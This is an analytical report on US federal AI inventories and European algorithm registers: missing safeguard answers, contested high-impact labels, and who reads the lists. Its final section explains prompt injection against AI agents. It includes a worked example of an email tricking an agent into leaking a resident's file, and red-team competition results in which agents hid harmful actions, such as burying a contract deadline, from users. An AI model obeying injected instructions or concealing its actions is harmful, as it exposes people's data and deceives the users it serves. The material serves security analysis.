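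The inventories are still good evidence that federal use of AI has grown. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, entries for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all entries roughly doubled. GAO asked the agencies to check which entries used generative AI, and all but Veterans Affairs did so in time. Changes in the definition of research are very unlikely to explain this ninefold increase, especially since they lowered the totals at NASA and Energy that year.

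Start dates are also useful for measuring growth, because they do not depend on when an agency listed a project. The IRS began 84 of its 126 active uses between June 2022 and June 2025. This somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the 126 exclude older projects that had already ended, but it is better evidence than the rise in the agency's inventory from ten uses to 126.

The inventory totals cannot show what share of federal AI has been listed, because nobody has independently counted the unlisted uses. They are also a poor basis for ranking agencies, because NASA can move from the middle of the list to second place without using much more AI. An individual entry is more reliable, because it shows that an agency has acknowledged a particular use. A missing entry for an AI agent is much weaker evidence that the agency does not use one, since the agency may be exempt or may not have listed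 it yet.

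## Analysis of the published federal data: blank, relabelled and rewritten entries

How much a reader can learn about a listed AI use depends largely on whether the agency labelled it high-impact. Brookings found that agencies gave this label to 445 of the 3,611 entries for 2025, or 12.3 percent. For each high-impact use that is fully deployed, OMB requires agencies to answer nine extra questions about its safeguards, its potential impacts and how they consulted users and the public. Agencies can skip these questions for all other uses.

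### Two counts of missing safeguards

Brookings reported that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics rebuilt its figures from OMB's file in August 2026 and found that each of eight safeguard fields was blank in 317 or 318 of the 445 high-impact entries, about 71 percent. AI Analytics says in its introduction that seven in ten agencies gave no answer, but the figures are for entries, not agencies.

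The two results differ because they measure different things.

| | Brookings | AI Analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Entries counted | Deployed high-impact uses, about 227 | All 445 high-impact uses |
| What counts as missing | A blank, or a safeguard still "in process" | Only a blank |
| How it counts | Any required answer missing | Each field separately |
| Result | More than 85% | About 71% |

Das and colleagues found that 102 deployed high-impact entries, or 44.9 percent, had no answer about potential impacts, which implies a total of 227 such entries. The other 218 or so high-impact uses were not fully deployed, so their agencies did not have to answer. If agencies left the field blank for all of them, these uses account for more than two-thirds of the blanks AI Analytics reported. The remaining hundred would then be deployed uses, which fits the count of 102. The blank rate among uses that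 required an answer is therefore closer to 45 percent than to 71 percent.

Brookings' figure is higher because it includes unfinished safeguards. AI Analytics found 91 entries with an impact assessment in progress. Adding these to the 102 blanks gives 193, or 85 percent of 227, the same as Brookings' figure. The exact match is partly luck, since some of the 91 may not be deployed, but the two counts are compatible.

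The basic totals also agree across sources. Brookings and AI Analytics both found 445 high-impact entries in OMB's data, and Das and colleagues, who used OMB's file as of April 2026, also counted 3,611 entries in all. AI Analytics' breakdown by agency adds up to 443, but the difference of two has no practical effect. AI Analytics warns that a search for "high-impact" will also pick up 110 entries labelled "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact", which would inflate the total to 555.

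### Why a blank is not a "no"

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 94 of the 102 blank answers about potential impacts. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the VA then posted a new inventory with all nine fields filled in for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had moved the other four of the 94 back to pre-deployment or retired them.

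The VA posted the new answers on its own website. Judging by AI Analytics' figures, OMB's file still had the blanks in August, so anyone relying on it would have thought the VA had not answered. Even if every new VA answer were a yes, at least about 44 percent of deployed high-impact uses would still lack something, assuming no changes at other agencies.

AI Analytics is right to publish a blank as "not stated" rather than "no", because an agency may have done the work without reporting it, or the law may allow it to withhold the answer. The VA left whole columns blank, which looks more like a decision about what to publish than 94 separate oversights. But OMB requires an answer for these uses, and a blank is no evidence that anyone did the work.

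Some answers give little more information than a blank. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already using a tool to score job applicants' résumés when it reported in the inventory that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment." In many Justice Department entries, the answer to every safeguard question was that the case owner had relied on the department's AI governance practices. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1 percent of deployed high-impact uses.

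Appeals are the rarest safeguard. Only 16 high-impact entries report an established appeal process, while 78 have one in progress and 34 mark the question as not applicable. AI Analytics calculates the 16 as a share of all 445 high-impact uses, which is less than 4 percent. As a share of the deployed uses alone, the 16 are about 7 percent.

### What "a principal basis" means

An AI system counts as high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. Most disputes are about how much the decision depends on the output.

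Das and colleagues found that agencies gave the high-impact label to almost half of the tools that sort cases for officials to review. For example, an AI might flag one visa application in fifty as suspicious, leaving an officer to read the flagged files and decide. The agency could argue that the AI only chose which files to read, but an applicant could reply that nobody would have refused her without the flag.

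OMB's memorandum M-25-21 leaves unclear when AI that contributes to a decision counts as high-impact. It says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, but a footnote adds that AI can be part of a process in a sensitive area without being a principal basis for the result. The memorandum lists 15 areas where OMB presumes AI is high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects and decisions about benefits. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must publish a summary of the decision where the law allows.

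The "principal basis" test changed the rules less than Brookings suggests. Brookings contrasts it with the 2024 rules, which it says covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compared the two administrations' memoranda and found "a principal basis" in the older definition too. The wording about influence came from the 2024 list of presumed uses, as Mondaq's *The Impact of New Requirements and Guidance for AI Governance* shows. In 2025 OMB used "a principal basis" in that list too.

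The 2025 wording weakens the presumption. In 2024, an AI risk assessment that significantly influenced a law-enforcement decision counted as rights-impacting until an official explained why it should not. Read strictly, the 2025 presumption covers only AI that is already a principal basis for a decision. Agencies often call a use "presumed high-impact" and then reject the high-impact label because the AI is not a principal basis. On the strict reading, the presumption never covered those uses, so the agencies presumably read the wording more loosely.

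Friedler and Selbst (2025) judged in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the two memoranda cover largely the same AI, although the newer list leaves out election systems and many uses in education.

### Critics and agencies

Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the principal-basis test is "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, said that it may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. People usually combine an AI's output with other information, so it is hard to tell how much the output mattered. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. That would be easier, but the question would also cover tools that only summarise the case file, and agencies would have to complete an impact assessment for each one.

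Agencies usually argue in their defence that their AI only supports a decision. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had 51 active high-impact uses in January and another 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department said that ELITE produces only standardised address data and that these data are not a principal basis for any significant decision. But an address can determine whose door officers knock on, so whether it is a principal basis for that decision depends on what else they check first.

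NASA, which has one high-impact use among its 425, told FedScoop that it had initially identified three as potentially high-impact but found on closer assessment that they did not meet the criteria. It added that most of its AI was still in research. That explanation is reasonable for a space agency but would be less convincing from the Department of Health and Human Services, which has a public health mission and two high-impact uses among 447.

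Offices within the same department apply the test differently. According to Brookings, ICE took uses out of the high-impact category when their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the label on uses whose output was not the "sole basis". Both could be correct, because an output can be a principal basis without being the sole basis. But the memorandum's wording is "a principal basis", and an office that reads this as "the principal basis" will label fewer uses high-impact.

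The Justice Department's entries for PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, are harder to reconcile. The Office of Justice Programs labelled it high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. Earlier reports linked the tool to decisions about early release.

### Which uses lost the label

Brookings compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories by matching entries with the same agency and name, which yielded more than 1,000 uses. Of those marked as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 (85 percent) were labelled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Eight other uses gained the high-impact label. Nine of the 32 that lost their label were Justice Department tools for law enforcement, including one that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

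Das and colleagues also looked for uses whose names had changed, and matched 1,332. They found that 228 of 272 labelled uses (84 percent) kept the label. The two studies agree closely, although one matched far more uses. Neither suggests that agencies used the change of administration to remove the label on a large scale.

Agencies often did not explain why they changed a label. Of the 44 uses that lost the high-impact label, 16 were moved to "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", which requires a written reason. The other 28 were moved to "not high-impact", which requires none, and 18 of those had no explanation. An agency could therefore avoid both the safeguard questions and the written reason by choosing "not high-impact".

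The linked data provide what appears to be mixed evidence that agencies are using the presumed category to avoid scrutiny, as critics have suggested. Of its 110 entries, only 16 are known to have had the stricter label in 2024. Another 44 were labelled neither rights- nor safety-impacting that year, so their agencies now give a reason where they previously gave only a label. One had no usable label in 2024, and the remaining 49 have no known counterpart from that year.

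Of the 110 entries, 109 had a reason, but there were only 69 different texts. Das and colleagues took this as a sign that many agencies assessed broad types of AI, often without looking at individual uses. Much of the repetition comes from the Justice Department, which used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, restating OMB's definition and adding that the AI does not meet it. The other 77 entries with reasons had at least 68 different ones, though some of these were weak too. Several Energy Department entries stated that the tool was in development and its impact "has not been determined", which justifies postponing a decision but not deciding that the impact is low.

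### Tracing a use through three inventories

Das and colleagues compare the federal AI inventories to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over that still shows traces of the older text. They chose the metaphor because each year's inventory replaces the last, with little indication of what changed. Their November 2026 paper covers all 6,454 entries in the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

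The hard part was finding the same use in different years. OMB's 2024 file has no identifiers, 704 entries in the 2025 file have none, and the 2023 identifiers have a different format. The researchers first paired entries whose titles matched exactly or nearly so. They then scored the remaining possible pairs within each agency for similarity:

score = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × office

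An algorithm chose the best set of one-to-one pairs, and the first author reviewed those that scored above a threshold. He accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51, as the same tool, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48. For 2024 and 2025, he accepted 170 of the 186 pairs he reviewed, and the other 1,162 matches came from the title rules.

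The links between years seem reliable. The researchers followed 150 uses from 2023 to 2024 and then to 2025, and also compared 2023 directly with 2025. The direct comparison gave the same result for 143 uses, found no link for six and gave a conflicting result for one. The method is more likely to miss a link than to create a false one, because an agency can rename a tool and rewrite its description at the same time.

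Next, the researchers compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, because otherwise a change in the form would look like an agency withholding information. The public file had 10 columns in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. OMB dropped questions about computing resources, whether documentation was available and whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and added one about operator training.

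Fewer required answers were blank in 2025 than in 2024. For example, the share of answers left blank on whether the agency bought or built the AI fell from about a fifth to under 3 percent. But most of the gains and losses came from two departments.

| Question | Uses compared | Answers gained | Gained at Justice | Answers lost | Lost at the VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the use involve personal data? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
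| What data did the agency use to train or test it? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does it have an authorization to operate? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

A government-wide improvement in completeness can therefore come almost entirely from one department starting to fill in a column. The comparison is much weaker for safeguards, because those questions were mandatory in both years for only 26 of the linked uses. Nine of the 26 had an answer about an impact assessment in the first year but not in the second.

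Some answers changed from one definite statement to the opposite. When asked about security approval, the Interior Department answered mostly yes in 2024 and mostly no in 2025, and 52 of its linked uses switched from yes to no. So many systems are unlikely to have lost their approval in a year. Officials may have reinterpreted the question, since an AI tool can run inside a larger system that holds the approval.

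### What disappeared from the VA's entries

The VA's Care Assessment Needs Score estimates health risks for veterans in the department's care. In 2024 its entry listed the data behind the score, including medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history. It named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as factors in the model, and stated that the tool did not involve personally identifiable information. In 2025 all three answers were blank.

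The VA left the question about personal data blank in all 159 of the 2025 entries where an answer was required, though it had answered the question for nearly all its uses the year before. Friedler told FedScoop that the department might still be taking the same care without publishing the details, but that their absence gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was. The fields the VA filled in around the April deadline were about safeguards, so they would not replace the missing descriptions of data.

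Other revisions are harder to notice because the fields are still filled in. ICE used Hurricane Score to estimate the risk that people in immigration proceedings would abscond. In the tool's 2024 entry, ICE listed false positives and bias as risks and reported an established way to contest a result. In the 2025 entry, it listed only false positives as a risk, no longer listed country of origin among the model's factors, and stated that the law precluded appeals. ICE may have changed the model, its legal interpretation or only the text, and someone reading only the 2025 list would not know that the entry had changed.

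### Changes around the April deadline

Several agencies met the April 2026 deadline partly by changing what their entries said. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from both of its deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists a first release on February 10 and later files dated April 7 and May 4, so the agency's "2025 inventory" has more than one version.

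Other updates added information. The Labor Department, which had not given risk levels before, identified one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from text. NASA told FedScoop that its high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its new entry listed monitoring as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The Departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when FedScoop checked in April. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), an advocacy group, saw "progress on paper, but gaps in practice" in the first year under the memorandum.

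Homeland Security posted changes to its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new list with January's and found that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguard fields for high-impact uses. But Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted its published safeguard answers. ICE had moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage, where it may be exempt from the safeguards. The reader's safeguard fields, which had all read "in progress", were now empty.

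The department also retired four uses, including Hurricane Score and the résumé tool. It may have retired them because they lacked the required safeguards, as the policy intends, or equally because they did not work as needed. The list does not include the reason. The department deleted the whole entry for another tool, an assistant that had helped staff answer travellers' questions since December 2024, so the July list has no record of it.

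### What missing identifiers prevent

A permanent identifier would make such changes much easier to follow. Das and colleagues could not link 801 of the 2,133 entries for 2024 to any entry for 2025. Agencies must list a retired use for one more year, so many of the 801 should have a counterpart. Some were probably renamed or merged, while others may have moved to the separate list of commercial AI or fallen outside the rules. Without a permanent identifier, nobody can say how many of the 2,279 unlinked entries for 2025 are new uses.

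OMB could fix much of this without asking agencies for new information. Its guidance already requires a unique identifier for each use and bars agencies from reusing one after a tool is retired. But it lets them remove the identifier column from their public lists. The Department of Health and Human Services, which has the largest inventory, is among the agencies that published no identifiers.

Identifiers would show that an entry had changed, but not why. Das and colleagues therefore recommend a public log of changes and a stated reason whenever a use enters or leaves the high-impact category. For the uses they could trace from 2024 to 2025, giving a reason for every downgrade would have required only 18 more explanations.

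## Interviews and traces of use: who reads the lists and what follows

Identifiers and change logs would help only people who read the inventories. Floridi thought a register could do some good even if nobody read it, because officials are more careful when somebody might look. The researchers Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied that a register could also mislead the public. Later studies offer some support for both views.

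### Floridi against Cath and Jansen

Cath and Jansen objected partly to what Amsterdam and Helsinki had chosen to list. They described the entries as "largely uncontentious bureaucratic municipal uses of AI" (quoted in Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*). The two cities had left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Cath and Jansen considered such choices political and warned of "ethics theater", in which a city displays a list of harmless systems and gives the public a false sense that somebody is supervising the AI.

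They also argued that registers take systems out of context. An entry for a fraud-detection model might describe its purpose and data accurately without mentioning that the city had just doubled its number of inspectors. The entry would make the model look like a technical matter, although residents might object mainly to the policy behind it.

The complaint about harmless systems applies less to the Dutch registers now than it did in 2020. Amsterdam has since listed two tools that use data about poor households or welfare applicants. In June 2026 the Dutch government's dashboard listed 41 entries as high-risk AI, 653 as impactful algorithms and 757 as other algorithms, so almost half had one of the two more serious labels. But organisations decide what to register, and they can omit a lot. Peljto and colleagues examined two of Germany's voluntary platforms and found no systems from the Federal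 Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that German police use AI.

### How many people look

In June 2023 two members of the Dutch parliament asked how often people consulted the national register. Van Huffelen answered that it had received just over 10,000 visitors since opening six months earlier, or about 400 a week (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2023). The total is fewer than one visitor per thousand residents. It excludes visits to separate registers, such as Amsterdam's, and dates from when the national register had only 123 entries. The dashboard now counts entries and organisations but not visitors, so it does not show whether readership has grown with the list.

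Few people could have visited the register, because few knew it existed. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reported that only 9 percent of the population had heard of it in 2023.

A register with few visitors can still be useful, because one journalist who finds an unlawful system can matter more than thousands of people who glance at the home page. Visitor totals do not show who came or what they did next, so researchers have had to ask people how they use the registers.

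### What readers told interviewers

The largest study of readers is ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), which the Dutch interior ministry commissioned. In May and June 2023 an interviewer spoke to 50 people in 43 video calls and watched them click through the register. Eight of the calls were with regulators, eight with academics and other specialists, and six with campaign groups. Only four were with members of the public and two with journalists.

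ICTU counted how many people made each common remark:

| Remark | People, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The register's goals and audiences are unclear, and it achieves none of its possible goals | 31 |
| The register is not very useful yet | 28 |
| The descriptions are hard to read | 28 |
| The register is a good initiative | 27 |
| The low number of entries is worrying | 24 |
| A whole chain of decisions might be a better thing to register than an algorithm | 20 |
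| I want to see the decision rules and how an algorithm used my data | 13 |
| A letter about a decision should refer to the algorithm involved | 8 |

These figures can't be read like poll results, because the interviewer did not put every question to everyone. The 22 people who did not call the register unhelpful may never have considered whether it was helpful. ICTU writes in its summary that most respondents found the register clear, easy and reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The interviewer also belonged to the team that builds the register, and people are usually polite to someone whose work they are reviewing, so the criticism is more convincing than the praise.

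Some of the problems were easy to fix. A search for "parkeren" (to park) found nothing, while "parkeer" worked. More than half of the respondents could not quickly find the page listing all the algorithms. The Dutch government says it has since made a growing number of the suggested improvements, so a new study might get a better response.

The 20 people who wondered about registering whole chains of decisions were close to Cath and Jansen's point about context, as were the members of a small citizens' panel run by Open State Foundation. *Transparante Algoritmen bij Justid* (Vos-Goedhart, 2023) reports how ten people read the only two entries in the register of Justid, the Dutch judicial information service. One algorithm sends notices about the end of a prisoner's detention or leave. A participant could not tell what it was applied to and said this caused "confusion and distrust". Participants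 also asked what happens after a mistake, whether an official can change the algorithm's result or only accept or reject it, and how someone could object. They felt the text was written to justify the government's use of algorithms.

Ten people, mostly from around Amsterdam, cannot represent the Dutch public, but their questions were reasonable and the entries did not answer them. Participants also suggested what would earn their trust. They cared more about which personal data the algorithm used than about its technical details, and they wanted to see the verdict of independent experts such as the data-protection authority, the Court of Audit or academics.

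### Watchdogs and officials

In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) reports that watchdogs and authorities in the Netherlands did not find registers useful at the time either, and that organisations disclosed information selectively. She analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people, some from public organisations that compile registers and others from oversight authorities and campaign groups that might use them. According to Peljto and colleagues, she also found that only 5 percent of entries included a fundamental-rights assessment.

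Nieuwenhuizen nevertheless concluded that registers are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise for public organizations". To complete an entry, officials have to consider whether the system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. Peljto and colleagues treat this disciplining effect as documented and cite similar findings from six case studies at Dutch public organisations. Nieuwenhuizen is more cautious, calling the effect "potential" in the summary. Interviews can show that officials think the exercise made them more careful, but testing whether it did would require comparing the decisions of organisations that register their algorithms with those of similar organisations that do not.

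Even if the effect is real, it only partly supports Floridi, because answering the form's questions could make officials think just as hard even if nobody outside the organisation saw the answers. If most of the effect comes from filling in the form, a confidential inventory would have much the same benefit.

Officials can also disclose less when they expect people to read the entries. Seven of ICTU's respondents asked why an organisation would publish a sensitive algorithm when the main result would be questions and trouble. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) listed "gaming the system" in a presentation on how organisations review entries before publication. Officials can also have good reasons to withhold details. Staff at the Dutch consumer and competition authority told NL Digital Government that they describe some algorithms only in broad terms because the details could undermine their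 supervision of companies.

According to Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen proposes writing registers for intermediaries such as regulators and campaign groups if the aim is outside accountability. This would suit the citizens' panel, but the intermediaries lack time and expertise. The Dutch data-protection authority (AP) called the register important for transparency in its *AI and Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands winter 2023 2024* (2024). It also reported that only a few regulators were receiving complaints from citizens about algorithms, possibly because people did not know where governments used them. The summer edition, *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), found that councils, local auditors, ombudsmen and the media had limited capacity to check municipal AI. Council members doubted that they knew enough about it.

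### A checklist without readers

Peljto and colleagues studied Germany, which has no national register. They turned a 2025 proposal for one into checklists and applied these to two existing platforms. One is the federal government's "marketplace of AI opportunities", which had 115 active systems in May 2026. The other is a broader platform with 1,305 AI projects, mostly from research and industry. For each checklist item, they recorded whether the platform fulfilled it fully, partly or not at all, or whether an outsider could not tell.

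Both platforms covered basic facts, such as a system's purpose, reasonably well but covered risks badly. The marketplace has fields for data-protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed. Neither platform had a clear way to comment on an individual entry.

The method needs few resources and is easy to repeat, but it gives every item equal weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing fundamental-rights assessment. The researchers also interviewed no readers, so the method can show only what a reader could learn. They recommend interviewing readers next, along with the people who run the platforms.

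### What journalists found in the federal inventory

The US inventory has produced more news than the European registers in these studies, probably because federal agencies must list uses they might prefer not to advertise. In its 2023 inventory, the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Amazon Rekognition, software that can analyse images and recognise faces. FedScoop counted this among the inventory's surprises and noted that no such use appeared in the department's 2024 list. The inventories don't show whether the FBI dropped the software or the department renamed or left out the entry.

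In early 2026 the Washington Post analysed the lists that 29 agencies had posted. Its article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government*, found 151 uses that mentioned immigration or the border or came from immigration and customs agencies. They included Mobile Fortify, an app immigration officers use to scan people's faces in the field, and a Palantir system that summarises and sorts tips from the public. ICE also listed ELITE and said officers reviewed its address data before making decisions.

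Disclosure clearly helped the reporters describe a whole set of enforcement tools in the agencies' own words and ask about particular ones. But we can't tell whether they first learned of each tool from the inventory without knowing what they had already learned from other sources.

The article also shows how easily a careful reader can misread the lists. It reported 2,987 "active uses" at the end of 2025. AI Analytics counts fewer than 1,500 deployed uses and pilots in the full inventory, so the Post's total almost certainly included more than a thousand projects still in development. The article also described four tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs, including one to identify suicide risks. When the reporters asked for comment, a spokesman said that none of the four had been tested or deployed, which someone using only the list might have missed.

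### What followed from disclosure

Cases in which a list led to questions are easier to find than cases in which the questions changed an AI system. In the best-documented case, the Dutch public broadcaster NOS reported on June 19, 2023 that critics called the national register a sham, and pointed out its blank fields. Three days later, two members of parliament sent the questions that produced the visitor figures. Van Huffelen replied on July 5 that some organisations had already improved their entries and that others, including the city of Utrecht, planned to.

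Parliament later asked every ministry for a plan to register its impactful algorithms as well as its high-risk AI. *Brief van de minister-president, minister van Algemene Zaken* (Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, 2025) reports that the prime minister's department had one algorithm in the register. In each case, politicians used the register mainly to demand improvements to it. Those demands are an effect of the register and may help later readers, but they fall far short of stopping a harmful system.

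The federal government has retired some of the tools that journalists and researchers examined, such as ICE's Hurricane Score, but it may have done so for reasons unrelated to outside attention. Success stories are also a biased sample, because a reader who finds nothing interesting in an inventory rarely publishes an article about it. The Rekognition and ICE cases prove that an inventory can reveal something important, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

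American campaign groups evidently thought the inventories were worth defending. In a letter in early 2025, 18 civil-society organisations asked the heads of OMB and the White House science office to make sure that agencies kept their inventories up to date, according to FedScoop's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page. OMB did continue the inventories, but the law already required them, so the letter may have made no difference. The letter doesn't contradict what Dutch watchdogs told Nieuwenhuizen, because a group can find a list disappointing and still prefer it to having none.

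### Uses inside government

An official could use an inventory to see what other agencies have and avoid paying twice for similar software. The Post counted at least 180 chatbots in the federal lists, many for routine tasks such as booking travel or getting IT help. Some agencies could probably share chatbots, though two with the same description may work with different internal records. The count also does not show that anyone has used the lists to cancel a purchase.

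The federal form has become less useful for tracing purchases. FedScoop reported that OMB's 2025 guidance dropped the question about procurement identifiers, the numbers attached to federal contracts, and added a request for the vendor's name. A name is easier for most readers to understand, but a large vendor may have hundreds of contracts, and the identifier would have shown which contract was involved.

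Auditors and campaigners have made more visible use of the lists, as GAO's and Bagchi's studies show. According to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior, Van Marum wrote in 2025 that the Dutch register increasingly served governments, supervisors and researchers as well as citizens, but he gave no figures. Researchers do read registers. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from instruments covering 72 countries. But much of this research assesses the registers themselves rather than using them to investigate what a particular system did to people.

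Filling in the form prompts officials to review their own systems, as Nieuwenhuizen described, and this is still the internal benefit with the most evidence. Some of ICTU's respondents described the same effect in organisations that register their algorithms. The benefit depends heavily on what the form asks. A form that asks for a legal basis may lead an official to discover that there isn't one, but it gives no reason to check which databases an agent's account can change.

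### Has anyone used a list to assess a security risk?

None of these studies or articles describes a reader who did. ICTU's table of common remarks has no item about security. The citizens' panel asked about errors, personal data and appeals, but not about attackers. The German checklist's security items cover encryption and login controls for the register itself, not for the AI systems listed on it. In the Post's article, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian worried about false information and about face recognition putting the wrong person on a watch list, both of which can happen without an attack.

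This is weak evidence that readers have no interest in security. ICTU's questionnaire had no questions about it, and both Dutch reader studies date from 2023, when few government systems could act on their own. Security staff may also rely on internal files, and interviews do not reach attackers who study a public list.

A security specialist who did consult the lists would often not find the facts they needed. The Post found that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text". That text could be a summary for an analyst to read or a command that another program carries out. An attacker who could influence the text would be much more dangerous if it were a command.

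## Attack tests and incidents: which facts decide an agent's risk

If the FBI tool outputs a command, a security specialist would next ask what the command can change and whose text can influence it. Participants in two public competitions have attacked AI agents about two million times, and developers publish their own test results. The competitions, developers' tests and some recent accidents give a fairly good idea of what an inventory entry for an agent would have to include.

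### How injected text becomes an action

Suppose a city's permit office has an agent that answers email. Its model only produces text, so a program passes the model's requests to the right tool and returns the results. The model starts with the office's standing instructions, a list of tools and an employee's request to deal with the morning's messages. It requests the inbox, and the program adds the emails to the model's input.

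As in the online shop example, one email contains an instruction from an attacker. Developers train models to treat an email only as information, but this training sometimes fails. The attacker may then determine the model's next request, such as one to open another resident's file.

The program sends that request to the permit database under the agent's credential. The database checks only whether the account has permission to open the file. The account does, so the database returns the file, as it would for a legitimate request. The model can then copy the contents into its reply to the attacker and tell the employee that it has answered the morning's email.

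Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar attack, in which an email contains hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they do not need to pick a victim.

The attack on the permit office fails if the agent never reads the email, if the model ignores the instruction or if the account cannot open the file. Only the second depends on the model. The office decides the other two when it sets up the agent, so it could record them.

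### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI held what was then the largest public red-teaming competition, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. The agents had 44 invented jobs, such as medical clerk and shopping assistant, and used simulated tools and records.

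*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents and that more than 62,000 succeeded. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions, while instructions hidden in material it read succeeded in 27.1 percent. For attacks meant to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 percent. A session could include several attempts, which is presumably why these rates are higher than the roughly 3.4 percent of individual attempts that succeeded.

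Participants chose their targets and the two kinds of attack covered different mixes of goals, so the comparison was not controlled. But that alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference for forbidden actions. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 also failed more often against attacks that arrived through outside content (3.77 percent) than against direct attacks (about 0.05 percent), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

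Gray Swan's next competition, in late 2025, covered only hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

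An attack usually succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and didn't mention it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user saw an ordinary summary and would have missed the deadline.

Because of this requirement, the success rates understate how often agents did what the attacker wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, almost twice its official rate.

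Earlier benchmarks such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent (both 2024) are now mainly of historical interest because fixed sets of attacks soon go out of date. Gray Swan therefore repeats its competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers also test their own models before release, often with automated attacks that adapt after each failure. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, cover tests with and without extra safeguards against prompt injection. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second filter also blocks dangerous actions.

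| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% and 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% and 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% and 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64% and 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

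We can learn little about Fable 5.1 itself from the coding figures, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request that Anthropic's cybersecurity filter flags. This happened for 95 percent of the requests in the first coding test and about 64 percent in the second. Without the extra safeguards, every successful attack in both tests was on the older model. That does not prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, since the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks.

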